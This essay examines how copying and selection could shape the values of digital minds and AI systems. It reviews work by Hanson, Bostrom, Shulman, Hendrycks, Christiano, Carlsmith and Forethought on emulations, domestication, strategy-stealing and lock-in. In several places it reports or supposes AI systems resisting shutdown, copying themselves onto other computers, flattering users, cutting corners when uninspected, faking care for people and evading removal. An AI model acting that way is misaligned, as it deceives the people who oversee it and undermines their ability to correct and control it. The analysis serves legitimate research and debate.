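Type A has the same advantage in every row, so the difference between rows comes entirely from turnover, which plays the same role here as deaths in a crowded human population. For digital minds, the turnover rate would depend on law and custom. If minds owned their computers and could keep them indefinitely, selection might nearly stop. If they rented by the month, each computer would be open to a higher bidder every month.

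Shulman expects that in a competitive rental market, even a modest productivity advantage would let one lineage outbid the others until they could no longer afford to exist. Shulman and Bostrom add that owners could erase an obsolete mind and immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware. Economic pressure might make such replacements very common.

Reason's reviewer doubts that copies would accept being ended, since each would be fully aware and have its own identity. If enough of them resisted successfully, turnover and selection would slow.

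A fixed number of computers also makes selection harsher for groups whose share of the population is falling. While there is spare hardware, these groups can still grow in number. Once all the hardware is in use, each additional mind of type A leaves room for one fewer mind of another type.

### Who decides which minds to copy

Copying Hanson's lawyer requires a lender and the lawyer's consent. If lenders would pay to copy many different lawyers but few of them agree, the values that spread are those of the lawyers willing to be copied. If thousands of equally good lawyers agree, lenders and employers choose which of them to copy, and wanting descendants gives a lawyer no further advantage.

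When minds are property, their wishes may have no effect on how much they reproduce. Dairy cows are numerous because people want milk, and a cow that wants calves does not have more of them. Similarly, companies decide how many instances of an AI model to run, largely according to what customers will pay for, whether or not the model wants to be copied.

Selection by investors can work faster than selection by reproductive success alone, because investors can act on forecasts of which lineages will succeed. Hanson expected them to seek out capable people with unusually extreme and pliable values, since copies of these people would be the most likely to repay their loans.

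In Econlib, Caplan uses this point against Hanson's predictions. Hanson often assumes that emulations would behave like typical humans in similar situations, yet he says that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan thinks they would pick the most "robot-like" people, who work constantly and never complain. The objection is strong, because a thousand people chosen for their work habits need not resemble humanity in anything else.

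Buyers may also want something other than productive workers. Bostrom and Shulman warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that people could mass-produce minds that reliably support a political cause. They also point out that firms and states may lack the sympathy for the minds they create that parents usually feel for their children. In these cases, the values that spread would depend on the buyers' goals and budgets.

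A few large buyers could also change the population abruptly. If one company runs half of all digital minds and replaces its model, half the population has new values overnight. The odds rule therefore describes a market with many small buyers much better than one with a few large ones.

Owners might not be able to control all copying. Hanson warned that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, they could make millions more and force the copies to work. Selection would then favor the traits the pirates wanted.

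A digital mind might also copy itself onto other people's computers. Sotala estimated that if personal computers became a hundred times as powerful, a mind could run 12,000 copies of itself by hijacking as many of them as the best malware operators of the time did. A mind's own drive to reproduce would then matter again.

### Editing values

Software could preserve values much better than any human community can. Bostrom notes that people could check repeatedly that a copy was identical to the original before running it. The copy's experiences might still change its values. Shulman's solution is to let each copy work for a limited time, delete it, and start a fresh one from the same saved state. A copy made years later would then begin with the same loyalties as the first.

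But Bostrom and Shulman point out that people could also directly reprogram a digital mind's goals. Whoever controls a brilliant engineer's file might copy it a million times and give every copy different loyalties, so the engineer's skills would spread without the engineer's values.

Owners could cancel selection for a value by changing it in enough of the minds that hold it. If those minds double in number every month while the number of other minds stays the same, owners would have to change the value in half of them each month to stop their growth. If each mind with the value left ten times as many copies per generation as each mind without it, owners would have to change the value in nine-tenths of them each generation.

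Exact copies also share weaknesses, so values that had taken months to spread could disappear in a day. Bostrom and Shulman warn that attackers could experiment on one copy until they found a way to manipulate it, then use the same method on the whole clan.

For AI, inheritance may also break down between versions. A new model trained largely from scratch will share its predecessor's values only as far as its training methods and data reproduce them. Copying would then preserve values almost perfectly within a version, but over longer periods selection would act on the training methods that developers chose to keep.

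Editing can also create variation, and selection stops without it. Hanson expected a few uploads with extreme values to take over quickly. After that, values would evolve only as fast as minds changed with age or adapted to extreme circumstances. Bostrom adds that learning, enhancement and combining parts of different minds would keep producing new variants, even if every copy were perfect. Shulman thinks competition could force owners to accept changes that make a mind more productive but might also alter its values. If the altered mind earned more than its rivals, owners would copy it along with whatever values it had.

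## Which values and traits copying would favour

Copying favours a value if minds that hold it leave more copies than other minds do, and if designers don't change it first. The values that spread need not be morally better. In Bostrom's example, a plague that killed all mammals would be fitter than they were, but that would not make the outcome good.

### Love of work and acceptance of deletion

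Robin Hanson expects an economy of emulations to favour minds that accept copying and deletion, love their work and have little interest in leisure.

Once competition has pushed wages close to the price of hardware, copying would favour minds that take less leisure, because a mind must pay for its hardware even while it rests. If a computer costs the same around the clock, a mind that works 12 hours a day must charge a third more per hour than one that works 16. Employers who see no difference in quality will hire the cheaper mind, and its earnings will pay for more copies.

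Spurs, which are copies made for a short task and then deleted, would need to accept deletion. A mind that would fight it is useless for this work, however skilled it is. If a few capable people already thought of deletion as no worse than forgetting an afternoon, employers could copy them and wouldn't need to persuade anyone else to accept it.

People clearly differ in how much they love leisure and how readily they would accept deletion, and an exact copy would inherit both traits. It is less clear that minds that love leisure must leave fewer copies. An owner could save a mind's state at the end of a good holiday and start thousands of copies from it, each of which would work for a few hours and then end. Because every copy would start rested from the same holiday, a mind that loves leisure would cost hardly more than one that doesn't. Copying therefore seems more likely to favour acceptance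 of deletion than a weak desire for leisure, at least where most jobs are short.

### The loss of enjoyment

Bostrom describes two worse outcomes as possibilities rather than forecasts. In one, minds remain conscious but give up humour, love, games, art and friendship, because minds that do nonstop repetitive work leave more copies.

In the second scenario, minds gradually outsource their own abilities. An upload that needs to do its accounts rents an arithmetic module instead of learning arithmetic. Later it rents a language module, and finally an executive module that makes its decisions. Modules built to a common standard work together better, so competition favours standard parts. Uploads that do everything themselves may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and fall behind. Eventually, the economy may run on highly intelligent machinery that contains no conscious minds.

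Even a modest taste for enjoyment could shrink a type's share of the population. Suppose minds that reinvest all their spare income double in number every month, while hobbyists spend a tenth of theirs on enjoyment and so grow a tenth more slowly. By the odds rule, hobbyists would fall from 99% of the population to half in about five and a half years, even though their numbers would still double every 34 days or so. Bostrom distinguishes this outcome, in which a type survives as a shrinking fraction of the population, from one in which it runs out of resources and dies out.

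Play and music survived human evolution, perhaps because they advertise hidden qualities, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts that this would protect them among digital minds. Many such displays attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying don't need. Auditors could also inspect a mind directly instead of relying on displays, just as lenders today check bank statements rather than judge wealth by an expensive watch.

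The prediction about consciousness depends on whether unconscious machinery can do the same work with fewer resources, which nobody knows. Bostrom concedes that human-like bundles of abilities may be the most efficient, for example if an arithmetic module works well only with a language module tailored to it. If consciousness comes with such a bundle, selection can't remove it without losing the efficiency.

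The loss of enjoyment is easier to believe, but minds could avoid it by waiting. The forum user EJT, replying to Dan H's *AI and Evolution* (2023), suggests that AIs with aims other than copying could put everything into copying while competition is fierce and pursue those aims once it eases. A mind that loves art could do the same. Selection would then favour patience, and the love of art would survive even while minds spent little time on it. This works only if competition eventually eases and the minds still love art then. Bostrom doubts that values would last that long unless minds passed them on almost unchanged.

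### Selfishness

Hanson and Bostrom mostly have emulations in mind. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies similar reasoning to the AI systems that companies and armies build. He expects the most influential ones to be selfish, meaning they behave in ways that spread their own kind, often at the expense of others. A system can count as selfish in this sense without intending to be, for example when it automates a job and leaves someone unemployed.

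Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Companies adapt models to different tasks, so models vary. New models resemble old ones because developers copy, modify or imitate them, and even a model trained from scratch usually reuses earlier designs and data. Customers also adopt some models much more widely than others.

Useful systems should win customers, but so should systems that only seem useful, if customers can't tell the difference. Developers reward models for answers that people believe are right, which can favour telling people what they already think. A system that a company has built into its daily operations is harder to switch off, so it tends to last longer. Hendrycks compares a system instructed not to break the law with one instructed not to get caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable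 and unlikely to be detected.

Hendrycks does not expect the usual causes of cooperation to protect people. Animals often help others who can return the favour, as well as relatives and members of their own group. But once AIs surpass humans at everything, humans will have little to offer in return. They aren't related to AIs, and a group made up only of AIs would outperform a mixed one. AIs might therefore cooperate with one another and leave humans out.

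This part of the argument applies once AIs no longer need people. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that humans will at first decide which systems get computing power, so a system will leave more copies mainly by pleasing them.

### Breeding or natural selection?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dogs meet the conditions too, but people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication because humans control reproduction. They admit that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army may want a lethal AI.

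They also argue that design plays a much larger part in AI development than in natural evolution. Developers can foresee some effects of a change, make large changes at once and borrow ideas from rivals. For selection to produce a selfish AI, selfishness would have to build up over many versions without any developer noticing and training it out.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, make a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios in *Evolvable AI* (2026), but they are much more worried. Their main objection, which Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is that developers select AIs for intelligence, the trait that lets humans control other species. Farmers, by contrast, bred animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which didn't make the animals harder to control.

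People bred dogs for obedience, which counts against the objection, but no dog breeder was also trying to make dogs smarter than people. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, because a chess program can only choose moves and has no way to resist control.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeders of complex AIs can test only how the systems behave, so they may miss rare failures. If a model did something harmful in one of every 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would miss the problem about 90% of the time, but 100 million tasks of real use would produce about 1,000 cases. If the behaviour also made the model slightly more profitable, its developer might keep selecting for it without knowing.

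Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either. He also argues that a language model in use has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. This is too strong, because customers may drop a model that admits its mistakes and keep one that hides them, and developers build on the models that customers keep. Boudry himself calls today's systems "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". Flattery seems to have spread because people rewarded it, though few would have asked for it.

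Another dispute is about models whose parameters anyone can download, modify and copy. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than breeding, because no one is in charge. Boudry replies that countless farmers with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, so having many human selectors should make one type less likely to take over. His argument is convincing where tastes differ, but less so for traits that nearly all buyers reward, such as low cost.

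### Could trustworthy systems be copied most?

EJT separates what an AI cares about from how its behaviour affects the number of copies it leaves. Parents who love their children for the children's own sake still leave more descendants. Similarly, an AI that cares about people could leave more copies than a selfish one if people prefer to keep and copy caring systems.

A selfish AI could pretend to care, but it would have to be patient, good at deception and aware of its situation. EJT thinks developers might remove selfish systems before they develop these traits. However, EJT concedes that a successful pretender would have an advantage, because it could cheat whenever cheating would benefit it.

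Cheating pays less if one discovery can harm every copy. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a model by Brennan and Lo to study risks that affect a whole lineage at once. Each instance takes one action with an inherited probability f and another action the rest of the time. If the first leaves x copies and the second leaves y, a large lineage multiplies in each generation by

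f × x + (1 − f) × y

The numbers x and y change with circumstances. In the long run, selection favours the value of f that gives the highest average *logarithm* of this growth factor. The ordinary average is misleading because a single generation with no copies ends the lineage, however fast it grew before.

Suppose an instance that follows the rules leaves two copies a month. One that cuts corners leaves three, except in the one month out of ten when owners inspect and it leaves none.

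| How often instances cut corners | Average copies per instance | Long-run growth factor per month |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% of the time | 2.35 | 2.28 |
| 70% | 2.49 | 2.32 |
| 90% | 2.63 | 2.22 |
| Always | 2.70 | 0 |

A lineage that always cuts corners leaves the most copies on average but disappears at the first inspection. Selection instead favours a lineage that cuts corners 70% of the time, and it would favour complete honesty only if owners inspected in at least one month out of three.

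The result changes if owners delete the whole lineage whenever they catch one instance cutting corners. Any lineage that keeps doing so will then eventually disappear, even if owners inspect in only one month out of ten. Trustworthy systems therefore have the best chance when owners treat one copy's offence as evidence against all the copies, which is reasonable if they are nearly identical.

Cooperation can also spread because it helps a group. Suppose four AIs each have 10 units and can put them into a shared pot, which doubles before all four split it equally. If all of them contribute, each ends up with 20. If one keeps its 10 units, it ends up with 25 and the others with 15. If nobody contributes, each has 10. An AI that keeps its units therefore does better than the rest of its group, but a group in which everyone contributes does better than one in which nobody does.

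EJT suggests that AIs may be able to read one another's code and keep cheaters out of their groups, which would make group selection stronger among AIs than among animals. But this doesn't answer Hendrycks's worry, because AIs that cooperate well with one another may still have no use for humans.

### What current systems show

Today's AI systems already show parts of this process. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats each cycle of model improvement as a generation. It calls the improvement Darwinian when developers select among existing variants and Lamarckian when later models inherit what earlier ones learned.

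A model can inherit another model's traits even when its training data contain no reference to those traits. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this "subliminal learning" in 2025. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell one model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too. Researchers have found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

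The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If so, other training methods may not pass traits on in this way. The explanation is harder to check for OpenAI's models because the company doesn't disclose how its training service works. Subliminal learning resembles inheritance but not selection, because researchers choose which model another learns from, and that model's preference for cats doesn't give it more successors.

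The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that Boudry discusses, comes closer to reproduction. It picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version and tests the result on programming tasks. Agents that do well are more likely to produce further versions. The agents vary, inherit traits from earlier versions and reproduce at different rates, but researchers choose the tests, so the system mainly favours programming skill.

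Selection can also spread traits that nobody is testing for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), language-model agents answered arithmetic problems in a market. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent that had an altered copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. In a comparison condition, they copied the prompt of a randomly chosen agent instead. The agents developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward, and such traits can spread along with profitable ones. The experiment is a good model of reproduction, although the agents inherited prompts rather than whole minds and the researchers did the copying.

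Users can act as selectors too. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users whose AI assistants play games similar to the shared-pot example. Less successful users copy the model and general attitude that more successful users chose. They can't see the assistants' strategies, so they could copy a cheat without knowing it.

Users have influenced which models survive. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people too much. User approval had favoured the flattery, and OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. That August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its chatbot when it launched a successor, then brought it back for paying customers after users who were attached to its personality protested. But customers were choosing among a few products, which is much weaker selection than competition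 among millions of varied copies.

Reports of models resisting shutdown are harder to interpret. *Instrumental succession* argues that such models are more likely to be imitating human behaviour in their training data than showing a drive of their own. Selection can act on the behaviour whatever its cause, provided it is heritable and affects the number of copies. Boudry notes that developers respond to such behaviour by retraining their models, so at present it probably reduces that number.

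Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. This is reproduction but not yet selection, which would require the copies to vary and compete. Simpler programs have already undergone selection in Tierra, a sealed digital environment where they compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there without anyone selecting for them.

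Boudry thinks AI systems will probably escape human control and reproduce on their own at some point. He and Müller and colleagues agree that, unless people then removed every copy, selection would tend to favour the systems best at evading removal, just as antibiotics leave behind the most resistant bacteria.

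## What could stop or steer selection by copying

EJT suggests that minds could copy themselves first and pursue their other aims later, which is part of a more general argument. If one patient mind wants to fill a galaxy with art and another wants to fill it with paper clips, they will compete in much the same way and differ only in what they do at the end. Selection would then change how minds behave without favouring either goal.

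### Why patience might be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks evolution gave animals selfish drives partly because animals plan badly. No animal works out that it needs offspring to achieve some distant aim, so the animals that left descendants were those with a direct urge to eat and mate. A mind that plans well doesn't need that urge, because it can copy itself to get help with whatever it cares about. Unlike a human parent, it can expect its copies to keep its goal.

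Christiano concludes that selection favours patience. Investors who care more about the distant future spend less today and end up with more of the wealth. Similarly, the minds with the most influence in a thousand years should be those that cared all along what the world would be like then. Christiano finds this encouraging because most selfish wishes are about the near term, so the future could well be more altruistic than the present.

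Carl Shulman applies the argument to space. Suppose one civilisation wants to create happy lives, and another wants only to expand as fast as possible. The first can send out robotic probes that are almost as fast, programmed to start creating happy lives once they reach the most distant accessible galaxies. Shulman guesses that the extra instructions might use a billionth of a probe's memory and slow it by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year. The exact numbers hardly matter, since a goal takes up little memory in a machine that must also store instructions for building spacecraft. Robin Hanson accepts the point, but only for minds with a lot of foresight and self-control.

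Christiano later put the argument in a general form called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that minds with good values can use any strategy that a mind with bad values uses to gain influence. If minds with good values control 99% of all resources and a rival controls the other 1%, they can split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the rival, and copy whatever it does. Each group should then do as well as the rival, so together they should keep their 99%.

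### What it costs to spend early

Few minds would want to put off everything they care about until the competition ends. If a group diverts 1% of its growth to its values, so that it doubles 99 times while a rival doubles 100 times, it ends up half the size it would otherwise have been. If the two started at the same size, the group ends up with a third of their combined total instead of half.

In general, if a group diverts a fraction d of its growth, then after a rival's n doublings it has 2^(−dn) of the size it would have had:

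| Growth diverted | After 50 doublings | After 100 doublings | After 177 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 93% | 88% |
| 1% | 71% | 50% | 29% |
| 5% | 18% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0005% |

The universe limits how many times a group can double. Without a limit, even the group that diverts 0.1% would shrink to a negligible share. A hundred doublings would grow one kilogram of hardware to more than half the mass of the Sun, and about 177 would use all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, most of which is out of reach because space is expanding. Better hardware could fit more minds into each kilogram, but even a billionfold improvement would add only 30 doublings. Over all those doublings, a group that starts with a kilogram of hardware and diverts 1% of its growth would still keep about a quarter of what it would have had by diverting nothing.

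Waiting might not take long, either, since 100 doublings at one a month take a little over eight years. A group that planned to spend a tenth of its growth on its values would gain enormously by waiting until then to do so.

However, these limits apply only to growth. Minds can still displace one another after all the hardware is in use, so a group that relaxes at that point keeps what it has only if its property is secure. The patient strategy therefore works only if the competition ends, which requires strong defences or someone to enforce property rights.

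### Values that put a mind at a disadvantage

In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. One is that some values rule out useful methods. A mind that refuses to lie, or to run workers that suffer, can't copy the methods of a rival that does both. As with the differences in the table, a small disadvantage compounds. If honesty slows a group's growth by 1%, the group will be half the size of its rival after the rival has doubled 100 times. But honesty may also earn a group more copies if owners punish a whole lineage for one member's offence, so it is hard to tell in advance whether honesty will help or hurt a group overall.

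Other values need resources now. Minds that want to protect humans must keep fragile bodies alive throughout the competition, and a rival could threaten those bodies with an engineered plague. Humans also want to enjoy their own lives. Christiano considers a case where humans control 99% of the world's resources but spend only a tenth of them on influencing the future, while an AI with the other 1% spends everything on it. The AI could end up with about 10% of the influence. This is a large loss, although Christiano regards it as a one-time loss.

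Minds that don't care about the distant future become less common, whatever else they want. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson tells readers that they may choose to pursue their current values with their current resources, but must accept that tendencies like theirs will become rarer. Christiano would agree. The claim that selection leaves final values alone is therefore true only of goals about the distant future. Selection would make a mind's wish to enjoy itself this afternoon rarer, but the wish that minds a thousand years from now enjoy themselves could persist.

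Keeping values constant also has disadvantages. A mind that cares what its successors want must check their values, and may hesitate to try a promising new design. Carlsmith points out that a mind with no such concern avoids both. If that advantage is large enough, selection would favour carelessness about values. Values would then vary more from one generation to the next, giving selection more variation to act on.

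Carlsmith worries most about minds that value growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake, which he calls "locusts". Locusts might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A mind that wanted paper clips couldn't do the same without destroying the material it needs to make them.

Shulman's argument limits the locusts' advantage somewhat. A patient group would also burn resources to expand faster, as long as it gained more than it burned. This becomes harder to justify as unclaimed space runs out. Locusts thus gain an advantage only by burning more than a patient group would.

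How much they gain from that also depends on warfare. One reader of the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defenders will have the advantage in space, and so estimates that unrestrained locusts would destroy around 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about space warfare. Nobody has the evidence to calculate such a figure, but the reader is right that secure defences would remove much of the danger.

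Carlsmith distinguishes locusts from the more familiar problem of wasteful competition. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so both would gain from a binding agreement. A locust has nothing to gain from agreeing to burn fewer resources, because it wants to burn them. Better ways of making and keeping promises could therefore end many arms races without stopping locusts from spreading.

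The strategy-stealing argument is a good reason to doubt that competition must eliminate every goal except reproduction. But it applies much better to patient minds with few scruples than to most people, whose values include scruples, present enjoyment and care for the vulnerable.

### A single world authority

If competition threatens what people care about, they could try to change which minds leave the most copies. Bostrom argues that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could do this. Such a policy would require a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) adds that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve.

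One such policy would be a tax. The hobbyists in the earlier example grow a tenth more slowly than other minds because they spend a tenth of their spare income on enjoyment. If the authority takes a tenth of the other minds' spare income, both groups grow at the same rate and selection between them stops. A 10% tax on everyone would not stop it, because hobbyists would still grow a tenth more slowly than the rest.

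The authority must therefore know what each mind values, and the patient strategy makes this difficult. If minds with very different goals behave alike while expanding, watching them won't reveal which will turn out to be locusts. Inspectors would have to read a mind's goals from its software reliably enough to catch minds designed to fool them.

The authority must also miss almost no one. A single mind that escaped and doubled every day would have a billion copies after 30 days, if it could find enough hardware. Computers are easier to detect than goals, so controlling the supply of hardware might be more practical than inspecting minds. But a group that left in fast spacecraft could build its own computers. The reader who discussed space warfare also worries about vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy everything it reached. If a small group could set it off, safety would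 require policing everywhere.

Even if everyone obeyed the authority, its policy could be wrong. Selection might also continue inside the authority, if the departments best at winning budgets grow fastest. Carlsmith notes that selection happens at many levels at once and questions whether anyone could, or should, stop all of it.

The main danger is the power needed to stop or steer selection. Carlsmith compares stopping new minds before they become strong to what the Greek god Cronus did when he ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how power could become permanent. It warns that people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. A dictator also never has to listen to opposing arguments, which makes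 moral progress less likely.

Hanson's idea of cultural drift suggests that harmful norms could build up under a world authority for a long time before anyone corrected them, because it would have no neighbours to copy from or lose to. Competition could spread bad values, but it also removes some bad institutions.

How much of this risk is worth taking depends on how bad the alternative would be. Carlsmith thinks a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds. Locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spacecraft and fight rivals, and they might be conscious if any mind that can model itself is conscious. But he doubts that joy or kindness to the weak would survive, and concludes that the best futures probably require substantial limits on competition, at least from locusts.

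A narrower arrangement might be enough. Forethought suggests that countries could sign treaties that AI systems enforce. Each country would have to prove to the others that all its military and police AIs obey the treaty, which would require a far better understanding of how AI systems work. Countries could agree to ban locusts and leave everything else to competition. The ban would still need inspectors, but they would look for one kind of goal instead of judging every kind.

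### Limits and charges on copying

Governments could also regulate copying without judging anyone's values. Shulman and Bostrom propose that parents post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or that governments hand out reproductive permits by quota. They defend such rules with a thought experiment in which people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely restrict this, so it need not be discriminatory to restrict copying by digital minds that can reproduce as easily.

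A bond stops minds from creating copies they can't support. But rich minds can post more bonds than poor ones, so the traits that earn money would still spread.

A quota could make copying more equal, depending on who gets the permits. If every mind may make one copy and every copy gets its own permit, the population doubles each round. To prevent this, copies would have to share their original's permits or wait for another mind to leave the population. Selection would then mainly favour minds that use their permits over minds that don't. If permits can be sold, selection would again favour minds that can pay for them.

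If the total number of minds were capped, new minds would still replace existing ones, so selection would continue unless the law also let existing minds keep their computers. That right would protect minds that have fallen behind but make it harder for better ones to get started.

All these rules depend on counting copies accurately and on other countries having similar rules. Suppose most of the world lets the number of digital minds double once a year, while one country with 1% of all digital minds lets its number double every month. If it had enough hardware, that country would have half of the world's digital minds in just over seven months. Other governments would be tempted to relax their own limits to keep up.

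### Votes and welfare

Copying could also turn elections and welfare systems into ways of gaining power. Suppose a country has a million voters, and a thousand of them make a thousand copies each. If every copy gets a vote, those thousand voters and their copies have just over half the votes. They could then rewrite the property laws and vote themselves benefits.

Shulman and Bostrom's remedy is to make a creator share its voting power with its copies. In the example, the thousand voters and all their copies together would still have a thousand votes, or 0.1% of the total.

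The government would have to record who copied whom and set a rule for minds that their owners have heavily edited. AIs trained from scratch have no original to share a vote with. Giving each of them a full vote would let a company train a million similar AIs instead of copying one, but giving them none could cost a mind its political rights because of how it was made.

The rule may also become unfair over time. Copies that have lived apart for years may disagree about nearly everything, yet each would have only a thousandth of a vote, while every human child grows up to have a whole one. Sharing votes also limits only the voting power a lineage can gain by copying, so a lineage that owned most of the economy could still buy influence.

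Welfare payments raise a similar problem. Suppose a government spends $200 billion a year on a basic income of $20,000 for each of 10 million people. If 10 billion digital minds then qualify on equal terms, everyone gets about $20 a year, which might support a digital mind but not a human. The programme would also reward whoever copied fastest, because each new copy pays for itself as long as the payment exceeds the cost of running a mind.

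A bond would make creators responsible for the cost. Governments could instead divide one payment among an original and its copies, but this could leave the copies destitute through no fault of their own. Paying humans more than digital minds would protect humans, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this privilege would resemble earlier doctrines of racial supremacy.

Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could satisfy nearly everyone. If digital minds got 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, digital minds would lose almost nothing. Humans could still be far richer than today, because the digital economy would be so large. The arrangement would be hard to maintain once humans are a tiny and relatively weak minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold the arrangement, including when they design their successors.

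This approach uses copying to protect a set of values instead of restraining copying. But it raises the question of whether consent means much when someone has engineered it. Shulman and Bostrom note that people accept parents teaching their children to respect their society's norms, but would be more troubled by parents who altered their children's genes to ensure that respect.

### Institutions that outlast their founders

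Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how an institution could protect chosen values for far longer than any human government has lasted. Forethought summarises their proposal, which relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially any intellectual work. A dominant power would:

1. train an AGI to understand a constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal
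2. give it the power to enforce the constitution, including against anyone building rival armies
3. store copies in many places, so that no single disaster could destroy them all
4. reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goals

Human institutions lack the last step, which Forethought compares to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution.

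This would counter selection directly, because the institution could stop a successful lineage from changing the rules. But if the original AGI misunderstands the constitution, or only pretends to accept it, the backups will preserve that error. A rival that seized the hardware could also replace every copy. And unless one power dominates the world, or countries agree on a common constitution, each institution must still compete with those outside its borders.

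Forethought thinks powerful people may be able to make their values last even without a complete plan. A government might secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure 20 more, then 40, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A government can control selection indefinitely only if its risk of losing power falls at each stage. If the risk stays at 10% per stage, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance of surviving forever is about 81%. AI could plausibly lower the risk by predicting threats and preventing rebellions, but there is no historical example of a government whose risk kept falling like this.

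Values could also persist without a world government. People who never die could keep their positions, and designers could give new minds the values of old ones. If defenders have a lasting advantage in space, whoever claims a star system first could keep it indefinitely. This advantage isn't only a danger, because it would also protect a patient group from locusts. But since it would protect good and bad owners alike, the first division of space would be extremely important.

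Forethought estimates that the expected variation in how good the future will be is likely to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is a judgement, and the argument for it assumes that very capable AI arrives soon and speeds up other technology. The mechanisms behind the estimate are more convincing than the figure itself. People have often tried to make their power permanent, and digital minds would remove two of the usual obstacles, death and heirs who disagree.

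The main risk of fixing values early is preserving a mistake. Forethought gives the example of Stalin filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. Well-meaning founders could also do lasting harm by fixing moral views that their descendants would have outgrown. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes the hope that people will reach a very good future even if few possible futures are very good, much as engineers learned to build aircraft although few ways of shaping metal produce one. A constitution that settled every question early would end the search for such a future.

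Founders could reduce the risk by making fewer rules permanent. A constitution might forbid locusts, protect minorities and set out how later generations can amend the rest. But a fast-growing lineage could exploit each provision for change, unless copies also share their original's vote on amendments. Forethought also warns that even a few minimal norms could gradually lead to much stricter control.
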